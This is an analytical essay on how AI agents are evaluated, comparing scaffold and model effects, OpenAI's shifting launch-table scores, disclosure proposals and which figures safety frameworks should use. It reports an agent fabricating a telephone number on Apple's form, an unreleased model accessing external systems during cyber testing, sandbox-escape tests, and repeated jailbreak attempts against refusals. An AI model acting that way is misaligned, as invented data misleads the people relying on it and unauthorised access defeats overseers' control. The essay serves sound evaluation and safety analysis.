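Some researchers have begun to test agents on real work. In May 2026, Kapoor and colleagues proposed the name "open-world evaluations" for tests that give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a live setting with real users or services. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and experts read the logs instead of relying on a single score. The definition is loose enough to include an experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler in a sandbox.

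In their first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent ran in OpenClaw, a scaffold that can use a browser and keep working for days, and had its own virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. They meant the programming to be easy and wanted to know whether the agent could deal with certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and the review process, steps that coding benchmarks leave out.

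The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of where its login credentials were. After asking for help, it found an access key that let it keep monitoring the review without signing in. A benchmark that allowed no help would have recorded a failure, although the agent could do nearly all the work.

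The logs also show behaviour that a pass mark would not record. When Apple's form asked for a telephone number, the agent made one up. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing and its App Store screenshot had visible formatting errors. The test cost roughly $1,000, but the agent spent only $25 of that on building and submitting the app. It spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had reached a decision. It later cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3 by using cheaper subagents and shorter notes.

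A single success is very weak evidence of reliability. After one success in one attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests cannot rank models, because two runs by the same agent may differ more than runs by different agents. Other researchers would also struggle to repeat the test, since Apple can change its process and later agents may find accounts of the experiment online.

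Human help makes the result harder to interpret because someone has to decide which obstacles are incidental. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was a judgement call. Help also means that the test measures what an agent can do under favourable conditions. The result is useful as an early warning, in this case that app stores may soon receive large numbers of submissions from agents, but a company cannot use it to estimate how often the same agent would succeed for an ordinary customer. The researchers also accepted OpenClaw's known security risks, which they expect to limit its use in practice.

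### How to attribute a gap

To separate configuration from tasks and users, an evaluator can first hold the model and tasks fixed while changing the scaffold, then hold the whole system fixed while changing the tasks. Suppose a company takes a sample of its users' past requests, restores the files as they were, and has people grade the results without knowing which system produced them. It might get these success rates for one model:

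| | Benchmark tasks | Users' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's scaffold | 80% | 50% |
| Product | 70% | 45% |

The evaluator's scaffold adds 10 points to the benchmark score. If the company put it into its product, users would gain only 5 points, and 30 points of the 35-point gap would remain. An evaluator needs all four cells to discover this.

The column for users' requests still combines several causes, which researchers can separate by changing one thing at a time. METR's study of maintainers changed only the grading and kept the model, scaffold and patches the same. Bean and colleagues kept the models and medical situations the same and put a person between them. The cleanest evidence on scaffolds comes from changing the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks the same, as in METR's tests of Claude Code and Codex or ARC Prize's two sets of results for Astra.

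Many published comparisons change several things at once. GDPval and GDPx differ in tasks, grading and models. Comparing FrontierCode's 13.4% with a score of around 80% on SWE-bench Verified has the same flaw, because FrontierCode's tasks are harder and its graders stricter. The rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench Hard came from both a new scaffold and corrected grading, which the HAL team later reported separately. Scores cited under one benchmark's name can also be graded differently. Kapoor and colleagues note that people often cite GDPval through GDPval-AA, which replaces the expert graders with a language model.

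When the scaffold isn't reported, it can be impossible to tell how much it contributed to a score. LLM Reference lists the harness for GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval as "Not recorded", so nobody could use that entry to repeat the test with only the scaffold changed. This kind of comparison is easier for GDPx because SemiAnalysis has named the products it used. Running Opus 5.5 on the same tasks in a plain ReAct loop would show how much of its 12% depends on Claude Code, and putting the contents of the relevant files into the prompt would show how much its score drops because it has to find them.

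## How do evaluators report both figures?

Readers can tell an evaluator's score from a product's score only if the publisher prints enough information next to each one. Leaderboards report scores in several ways, which support different conclusions.

### One scaffold, several scaffolds or a named product

In SWE-bench's bash-only table, every model runs in the same scaffold. The same is true of the SWE-bench Pro table from Scale, an AI data company. Any difference between two scores in the same table therefore comes from the models or from chance.

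However, a fixed scaffold can hide how much a product would add to a model's score. Zhang and colleagues cite figures from March 2026 in which the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in Scale's scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% there and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain about twice the spread among the six models. The ranking may also change in another scaffold. Adding a search subagent to otherwise identical software raised scores by only about 2 points but reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

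Mixing scores from fixed scaffolds with developers' own figures causes larger errors. On SWE-bench Verified, Grok 4 scored 58.6% in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in the scaffold of its developer, xAI. Comparing xAI's figure with another model's SWE-agent score would give Grok 4 an advantage of at least 13 points that came from its scaffold.

HAL runs some models in several scaffolds and lists the cost of each run. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on SWE-bench Verified Mini in SWE-agent but 34% in HAL's generalist scaffold. But coverage varies by benchmark. In the data that Hardy and colleagues analysed, 12 of the 18 models tested on AssistantBench ran in two scaffolds, compared with only one of the 13 tested on USACO, a set of competitive programming problems.

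Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index scores a model together with a named product. According to TNW, Astra in Codex scored 67, tied with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, while Fable 5.1 led with 70. A combined score is the most useful kind of figure for someone choosing a coding agent, but it cannot show whether Codex helps or hinders Astra.

Others who quote the score may also omit the product's name. OpenAI's launch table for Astra reprints the index under the models' names alone, and it has no entry for Fable 5.1. Readers also need to know which version of an index produced a score. Soon after Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its separate Intelligence Index with harder tasks, so scores from the old and new versions are not comparable.

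### ARC Prize's two conditions

Since September 2026, ARC Prize has had two labelled conditions for ARC-AGI-3. Standard harness scores allow comparison between models, while Provider Adapter scores show how well a model does with its developer's own features for long conversations. ARC Prize announced that it would report both from then on, although its testing policy says only that it may.

ARC Prize also publishes more about its tests than most companies do. For each model, it writes a configuration file that specifies the reasoning levels and token limits, and it publishes replays of the games. It promises to declare any additional tools and to explain why if it leaves out a reasoning level.

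ARC Prize's practice doesn't match its rules on cost. Its policy caps each run at $10,000, and according to the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, only systems below that amount appear. All 12 of Astra's published runs cost well over that. If ARC Prize held other models to the cap, some may have had less room to improve their scores than Astra did.

### How 99.9% came to stand next to 7.8%

OpenAI's launch table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and the other two from the Standard harness. In a footnote, OpenAI says that Astra ran with two changed settings that better match real use, but does not give Astra's score without these changes or mention that the other models ran without them.

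Many news reports repeated the comparison with Sol without the caveat. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* also reported that Astra had reached human parity on the benchmark, a claim based on its results with the adapter. The Next Web later acknowledged that its coverage had mixed the two harnesses, and gave the like-for-like scores as 62.7% and 7.8%.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
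|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The press comparison changes both the model and the scaffold. The difference of 92.1 points consists of

(62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2.

The first part compares the models in the same scaffold, and the second compares Astra's best results in two scaffolds. Astra's reasoning effort also changes in the second part, from max to high.

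The empty cell is for Sol's score with the adapter, which is needed to calculate Astra's lead when both can keep their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize did not include that score in its announcement. In OpenAI's own test on the public games, similar settings nearly tripled Sol's score, which suggests that the missing score would be well above 7.8%. Astra's lead with the adapter could therefore be larger or smaller than 54.9 points, but is probably less than 92.1.

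Even a report that gives both scores can describe the conditions badly. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* includes the 62.7% score, but calls the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. A competitor cannot use the adapter's features to improve another model, but TNW points out that any company building a product on Astra can use them.

### A launch table that kept changing

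In a Fortune article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch post. OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. By about 5:20 p.m., results on five benchmarks had changed, and some later changed back.

| Result (%) | First version | About 5:20 p.m. | Later version |
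|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78 | 87.8 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), Sol | 5.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 54.5 | 56.4 | 56.4 |

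Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score was 83% when Forlini wrote her article on 4 September, which means the figure changed at least three times. The later version of OpenAI's table also raised Fable 5's score on the same benchmark from 87.8% to 90.2%.

TNW concludes that the changes mostly favoured OpenAI's new model, Astra. They did so on three of the five benchmarks, though on one of those Astra gained only 0.2 points. The other two changes reduced Astra's lead by raising Sol's score on ExploitBench and the Claude models' scores on HealthBench Professional.

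OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run. It said it had made the changes to make the figures its best estimate of how the available model performs. But OpenAI also told her that the 11.5% for Sol came from a reasoning level it doesn't sell for Sol, so that figure didn't fit this description. OpenAI said it was considering a return to 5.5%.

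Sol's revised score of 11.5% is also confusing because ExploitBench has two versions. On the original, Sol scored 78.5% and Astra scored 100%. The revised score is from OpenAI's internal version, which contains 20 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39% on that version. TNW's account of the revision doesn't distinguish between the two, so a reader could easily think that Sol scored 11.5% on the test where Astra scored 100%.

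OpenAI now lists 5.5% in the table and mentions the 11.5% in a footnote, where it attributes the lower score to the benchmark's turn limit. This explanation differs from the one it gave Fortune, but the higher-scoring run may have had both more turns and more reasoning. The footnote does not give the number of attempts. One pass-or-fail attempt at each of the 20 flaws can only produce a multiple of 5%. Ten attempts per flaw would fit 5.5%, 11.5% and 39%, with 11, 23 and 78 successes out of 200.

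Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the revisions. He told Forlini that the model version, its time and computing limits, the harness and the grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. Such changes could explain why OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in its draft for journalists to 99.9% in the published post. ARC Prize got the same two scores with the adapter, 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI probably just switched to the higher of two valid scores.

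Last-minute work explains the changes in the hallucination rates less well. The rates fell for both models after the post first appeared, then returned to exactly their earlier values, so OpenAI probably restored the old figures instead of running the test a third time. Chen would like companies to explain what changed in an evaluation whenever they revise a score.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford are more suspicious. They told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions to get better scores for their marketing. Both also co-wrote the reliability study by Hardy and colleagues, so their comments and the study are not independent sources.

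### What developers disclose about their own tests

Developers usually explain their test conditions one benchmark at a time, so the amount of detail varies. OpenAI does not say which reasoning effort produced each of its scores, but it does give the number of attempts for SRE-Bench, where agents work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. For ExploitGym, OpenAI says it removed the six-hour time limit and switched off production safeguards.

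Some footnotes show that models were tested under different conditions. On FrontierCode, Astra was told to avoid unnecessary complexity and produce code that maintainers could merge, an instruction similar to part of its instructions in Codex. OpenAI says it did not optimise the instruction for the benchmark. But the footnote mentions only Astra, so the instruction may account for some of Astra's lead over Sol (64.5% to 60.6%).

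Developers also modify benchmarks. According to OpenAI, Anthropic made three modifications to BenchCAD, a design benchmark, for its Fable 5.1 system card, and changed both the tasks and the grading in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. OpenAI kept Anthropic's modified scores for BenchCAD but used the official settings for OSWorld 2.0. Two columns of OpenAI's table can therefore have the same test conditions for one benchmark but not for another.

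System cards should include such details, but they don't always. Reuel and Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card gives almost no information about OpenAI's hallucination test, not even the number of items. That number matters for judging the revision from 4.2% to 2%. With 200 items, the margin of error on 4.2% would be about 2.8 points, so the change could be due to chance. With 5,000 items, it would be about 0.6 points, so something in the test must have changed.

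OpenAI's launch table doesn't give a deployed score beside the ceiling score for any capability benchmark. The closest thing is a safety test of agents on computer tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI gives the results with and without AutoReview, a protection that Codex users normally have.

| Unsafe outcomes | Without AutoReview | With AutoReview |
|---|---|---|
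| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Sol's rate is about nine times Astra's without AutoReview and 2.4 times with it. A customer deciding whether to upgrade for safety would get a very different impression from each ratio. OpenAI notes that its test left out the confirmations that Codex users see, so even the figures with AutoReview don't fully describe the product.

OpenAI also monitors the deployed version's tool use, and reports in the system card that this monitoring takes significant computing power. A table with two columns for each capability benchmark would show whether such additions affect ordinary work.

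### Proposals for better disclosure

Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark submission include a "Harness Card". It would cover seven areas:

- execution, including sandboxing, network access, time limits and the maximum number of steps
- tools, including how the scaffold describes them and reports errors
- context, including memory, retrieval and compaction
- scheduling, including retries, delegation and stopping rules
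- observability, meaning which logs others can inspect
- verification, such as running tests or checking the output
- governance, including permissions and points where a person must approve an action

The card has no field for reasoning effort, the number of attempts per task, or the provider's safeguard classifiers. Two tests of Fable 5 could therefore have identical cards and very different scores if one falls back to a weaker model and the other counts refusals as failures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone might not stop a company from choosing the harness that gives its model the best score.

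They recommend that anyone who wants to separate the effects of model and harness run at least two models in at least two harnesses, with everything else held constant. ARC Prize's results for Sol and Astra have three of the four scores this requires. For larger grids, they suggest two measures:

HV(M) = variance of model M's scores across harnesses

MV(H) = variance of the models' scores in harness H

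They tried this with three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per combination. The minimal harness kept the whole history and had no retries. The improved one summarised old steps, simplified the tools and retried failed calls. The full one also had the model check its work and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong.

| Score (%) | Minimal | Improved | Full |
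|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |

The variance across harnesses averaged 18.48, compared with 2.37 across models, a ratio of 7.8. But the test's design made a high ratio likely, because Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. A test of models with very different abilities in three similar harnesses could produce more variance across models than across harnesses. The researchers do not claim that the ratio applies elsewhere.

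They also report that in six of nine cases, two models changed order between two harnesses. Three of those six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. The experiment is stronger evidence that better harnesses raised all three models' scores than that they changed which model was best.

Hardy and colleagues advise evaluators to start earlier, with the claim a score is supposed to support. For example, if Astra works unusually well in Codex, knowing that is useful to a company that will use the two together, but the effect distorts a ranking of models alone.

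Once evaluators have chosen the claim, they can use their budget to address whatever limits its reliability. They need more scaffolds if a ranking of models changes with the scaffold, and more benchmarks if it changes with the type of work. Hardy and colleagues project from existing data that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The projection assumes that the added benchmarks are about as informative as the first. Spreading the tasks this way would not help someone who only cares about one type of work.

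### Papers that understate what AI can do

Launch tables tend to show a model at its best. Academic papers often make the opposite error by testing older or cheaper models with little elicitation and then drawing conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search. The study's abstract states that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

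To find out how common the problem is, they searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and identified 18,574 that evaluate language models. They compared the tested models with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between tested models and the best available one grew by about 4 points a year.

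The size of the gap is uncertain because the audit had to estimate many of the test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full state when the tests took place. Among 746 papers that state the date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Authors who report dates may choose their models more carefully, so this lower figure may not be typical either. Both figures show a gap in the same direction.

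Papers also often fail to disclose settings. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts report whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts nevertheless draw conclusions about "AI" as a category.

Some evaluators illustrate how the effects of several weak choices could compound by multiplying the share of capability that remains after each one. If nine choices each preserve 90%, 39% is left. Their example, based partly on published scores, comes to about 12%. But it assumes that the effects are independent, and four of its factors also involve a change of model, so it overstates how well anyone can separate these effects.

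The audit shows that many papers cannot support a claim about current AI. It did not repeat any of the studies with a newer model, so it does not show that their findings would change. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting the model and its settings. They want journals to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on it.

### Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The table below reports Astra's best result in each of ARC Prize's conditions. It includes the effort, attempts and safeguards that the Harness Card omits. A blank cell means the information is not in ARC Prize's announcement, its testing policy or OpenAI's launch post.

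| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Semi-private games | Semi-private games |
| Exact version of the model | | |
| Context | Notes the model chooses to keep | Private reasoning retained, long conversations compacted |
| Tools beyond the game's own actions | None | None |
| Reasoning effort | Max, the best of six levels | High, the best of six levels |
| Attempts | One run | One run |
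| Cost | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Safeguards during the test | | |
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Margin of error | | |
| Score on the same games in Codex or ChatGPT | | |

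## Which figure should a safety decision rest on?

OpenAI published ceiling scores for Astra but almost no deployed scores, so a regulator who wanted both would have to ask for the rest. Which figure the regulator needs depends on whether the decision is about releasing a model, choosing which safeguards to add, or setting how well to protect its weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour. Companies usually make these decisions under a published policy that sets capability thresholds and the protections each one requires. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, twelve companies have such policies, and Anthropic was the first, in September 2023.

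### The argument for the ceiling score

These policies are mainly about rare and very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A few capable attackers might be enough to cause harm on that scale, so it is not very reassuring that the average customer gets less out of a model than an evaluator did.

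The argument for using the ceiling score has five premises. Some apply differently to closed models, which people can use only through a provider's servers, than to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Premise | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds improve without retraining | Yes, but the developer can respond | Yes, and nobody can recall the weights |
| Outsiders can build their own scaffolds | Yes, within the provider's limits | Yes |
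| Users can run the model without the provider's limits | Only if someone steals the weights | Yes |
| The provider's safeguards can fail | Yes | Users can simply leave most of them out |
| Developers use the model internally with fewer restrictions | Yes | Yes, before release |

There is strong evidence that better scaffolds can raise a model's scores. Claude Opus 4.5 gained about 36 points on CORE-Bench Hard, with no retraining, when testers switched it to Claude Code. If a new scaffold made a closed model dangerous, its developer could tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. But testers of an open-weight model have to allow for every improvement people might make for as long as they keep using it.

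People can build a scaffold without access to a model's weights. Han and colleagues reached 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with GPT-5.6 Sol by adding tools to Codex. But anyone who builds on a closed model must get past its classifiers and pay for its tokens. Someone who downloads an open-weight model avoids both and can also fine-tune it to stop refusing. The score of the developer's own chat product is therefore very weak evidence of how people could misuse the downloaded version.

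A closed model would be in almost the same position if someone stole its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, partly to make their weights harder to steal.

Safeguards can also fail without any theft. A high refusal rate per request may not be enough against someone who keeps trying. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's test of tricks for getting forbidden cyber assistance. If each new trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one of ten would work about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and Astra's classifiers may stop a request that the model accepts, so 59% is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed.

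Internal use can be dangerous before there is any product to test. OpenAI tightened controls on its research systems in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The model had no deployed score that could have revealed this risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses internal and external use separately, and for some kinds of misaligned behaviour it rates catastrophic harm as less likely from external use than from internal use.

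Developers do restrict internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training clusters with no internet access and monitoring of every internal deployment that uses tools. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to escape the sandbox. That test is useful only if the models use their full capabilities, so it needs good elicitation too.

For open-weight models, the five premises make a strong case for relying on the ceiling score. For closed models, they show how much harm could follow if the safeguards failed, but not how likely the safeguards are to fail.

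### The argument for the deployed score

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A regulator who looked only at the ceiling score would consider releasing Fable 5 to the public as dangerous as releasing Mythos 5, and would give Anthropic no credit for the classifiers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

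The deployed score is also a better guide to what typical users can do. Most Astra users will not give it 64 subagents and more than a day for one problem. A government that wants to know how agents will affect employment next year should look at products with their usual settings and prices. Even the deployed score may be too high for that purpose, since it comes from benchmark tasks.

A randomised trial published in February 2026 gives some evidence that benchmark scores can overstate the danger from ordinary users. It tested whether access to models from mid-2025 helped novices do biology laboratory work. Among the 153 participants, 5.2% of those with access succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. As in Bean and colleagues' study of medical advice, the models gave no measurable benefit on the main outcome.

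The percentages correspond to four successes among 77 people and five among 76. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse with a model to 7 points better. The result is therefore consistent with the models doubling the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had.

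The models were also more than six months old when the results came out, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The trial did not test experts, who may know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. It also provides little evidence about cyberattacks, where an agent can do the work itself and the user's laboratory skills don't matter.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent in the laboratory. It is weak evidence that the models added no risk, because a rise of only a few percentage points in the success rate among people who try might cross a threshold for catastrophic harm. It is also little help in predicting what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. A developer who relied on the trial to release a new model without biological safeguards would be assuming that the result also holds for that model.

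### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to fulfil them. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that companies can comply in other ways, and that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

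The Code requires developers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in their own risk scenarios when they test a model. Tests must also match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools. Expected use includes systems that the developer is only considering. It also includes systems that people already build with similar models, if the developer knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. A company that sells only a chat product may therefore have to test its model as a coding agent.

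Before release, the developer normally sends the EU's AI Office a report comparing the model's risks with safeguards in place and with its capabilities fully elicited. This is close to requiring both figures, although the report compares levels of risk and the Code does not require a benchmark score for each. The Code also requires developers to test how well their safeguards withstand attack, which an ordinary deployed score does not measure. For example, Fable 5 scored low on science when refusals were counted as failures, but the questions were not designed to get past its safeguards, so the score does not show how many dangerous answers a determined attacker could get.

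Because developers write the scenarios themselves, a company that imagines only unskilled misusers could meet the requirement to match misusers with a fairly weak test. The Code is more specific about theft of the weights. Developers must consider attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. At AISI's average of about $10 per cyber run, that budget would pay for more than 100,000 attempts. If such an attacker is realistic for theft, a misuse test with ten attempts per task is a poor match.

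The Code addresses later improvements in two ways. First, the developer must include a safety margin for poor elicitation, capability gains after testing, and people getting around the safeguards. Second, the developer must update its report when more tools, more computation or further training materially change what the model can do. If the developer makes such a change itself, it must finish the new assessment before release. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

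The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with these requirements. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### What the developers' own frameworks require

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the Code, so they have agreed to match their testing to both misusers and expected use. Under their own frameworks, they divide the question differently, first assessing what the model can do and then whether the protections are good enough.

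For example, OpenAI rated Astra Critical because, "with the right tools and access", it can discover new flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without needing human direction at every stage. This standard covers what the model can do in favourable conditions, whether or not a default ChatGPT account provides them. OpenAI then decides separately whether the safeguards are sufficient, with reviews before it moves a model from research to internal use and from there to customers.

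Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, or if they had passed the threshold but the required safeguards were in place. The first condition requires a ceiling score and a margin, and the second also requires evidence about the deployed system. The current version, 3.3, which took effect in May 2026, keeps capability thresholds but relies on regular Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all deployed models.

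Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without additional mitigations. Under the original 2024 version, Google DeepMind would consider the deployment context when planning its response to a model that had reached the warning level. It therefore tested for capability first and considered the deployed product afterwards.

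The three companies also allow for later improvements in different ways:

- OpenAI's framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI has been preparing a new version of the framework since August 2026.
- Anthropic can update its assessment of a particular model between Risk Reports, and version 3.3 revised how it does so.
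- Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests, which a model should pass some time before it reaches a critical capability level. In 2024 it aimed to repeat them after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the scale of training, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

A better scaffold, which an outsider could build without any new training, would not directly set off either of Google DeepMind's 2024 triggers. The company has since added more capability levels to track. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the latest version as an improvement but criticizes it for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

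### A safety margin, worked through

Suppose that a developer will add stricter safeguards if an agent can complete 50% of a set of cyber tasks. The developer tests the model in a simple scaffold, and it completes 30%. Let T be the threshold, s the measured score and a the allowance for better scaffolds. The developer should act as if the model had reached the threshold when

s + a ≥ T.

Here the decision changes at an allowance of 20 points. Earlier comparisons that tested the same model in two scaffolds suggest very different allowances.

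| Comparison | Gain (points) | Adjusted score | Stricter safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, ReAct to Claude Code | About 0 | 30% | No |
| GPT-5.3 Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminus 2 to SageAgent | 13.7 | 43.7% | No |
| Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, CORE-Agent to Claude Code | 35.6 | 65.6% | Yes |

METR measured a time horizon, so "about 0" means it found no clear gain. The CORE-Bench result alone could support either decision, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to 54 points, which would put the adjusted score between 47% and 84%.

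The developer should choose the comparison that most resembles its own test. If the cyber tasks involve long terminal sessions and a bare scaffold, the Terminal-Bench figure might be more relevant than the CORE-Bench gain, which comes from reproducing scientific papers. If the developer has already tested the model in Claude Code, using the CORE-Bench gain could count the same improvement twice, since the allowance is for scaffolds the developer has not tried.

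Adding points is also crude when the measured score is low. Adding the CORE-Bench gain to a score of 10% gives about 46%. But the move to Claude Code also multiplied the odds of success by 4.8, and applying that factor to 10% gives only 35%. If the threshold were 40%, the two methods would lead to opposite decisions.

### Are such margins just guesses?

Companies have had trouble setting margins. In an October 2024 review, included in its online policy history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. Its first policy had also called for a buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but the company found that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques. It used observations and rough predictions instead, and judged that the risk was minimal at the time. Predicting scaffold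 gains may be even harder, since they don't follow a smooth trend with scale.

Nobody can justify an allowance of exactly 15 or 25 points, as the objection says. But leaving out the margin sets the allowance at zero, which is also a guess, and the CORE-Bench result shows that guess can be badly wrong.

The developer also doesn't need an exact figure. In the example, it only has to judge the probability p that someone will find a scaffold worth 20 points or more. If stricter safeguards cost C and going without them when they are needed would cost L, the safeguards are worthwhile when

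pL > C.

If L is 100 times C, they are worthwhile when p is above 1%. A gain of 36 points is already on record, so it would be hard to argue that p is lower.

The problem with this reply is that if L is large enough, the formula justifies strict safeguards for every model, whatever the test result. C also has to include the legitimate work that safeguards block, which for Fable 5 included a large share of ordinary science questions. A developer therefore needs some evidence that gains of the required size are possible on the kind of task it is testing.

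Developers can improve their guesses by publishing them and checking them later. The Code says a margin should take account of how accurate similar assessments have been. Pimpale and colleagues did something like this for SWE-bench Verified, and their high-elicitation forecast was much closer to the result than their low-elicitation one.

When the evidence doesn't settle whether a model has reached a threshold, a developer can also take the precautions without deciding. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to determine with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

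### Which decision needs which figure

Before releasing open weights, a developer should use the ceiling score with a generous margin and include fine-tuning in its tests. Its own product's deployed score is of little use, because the people most likely to cause harm have no reason to use that product. The ceiling score should also determine how well a company guards its weights and how it contains a model during training and internal use. According to Mathur, Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before training or internal deployment begins, when there is no deployed score yet.

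Deciding whether to release a closed model to the public may require both figures. If the ceiling score plus the margin is below the threshold for a risk, the developer doesn't need extra safeguards against it. If the total is above the threshold, the developer needs to know how much of the dangerous ability people can still get from the product, including people trying to defeat its safeguards. A low deployed score from cooperative users would not be enough to establish this.

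The same applies when access depends on who the customer is. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). The Critical rating describes the model's ability, but the safety of the release also depends on the vetting and on what approved customers can make the model do. OpenAI would therefore need a separate deployed score for each level of access.

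The deployed score is the better starting point for forecasting economic effects or for a company choosing between two agents, though the company's success rate on its own tasks is better still. The ceiling score also matters when these decisions involve planning a year or more ahead, because a future product may include the scaffold that only an evaluator uses today.
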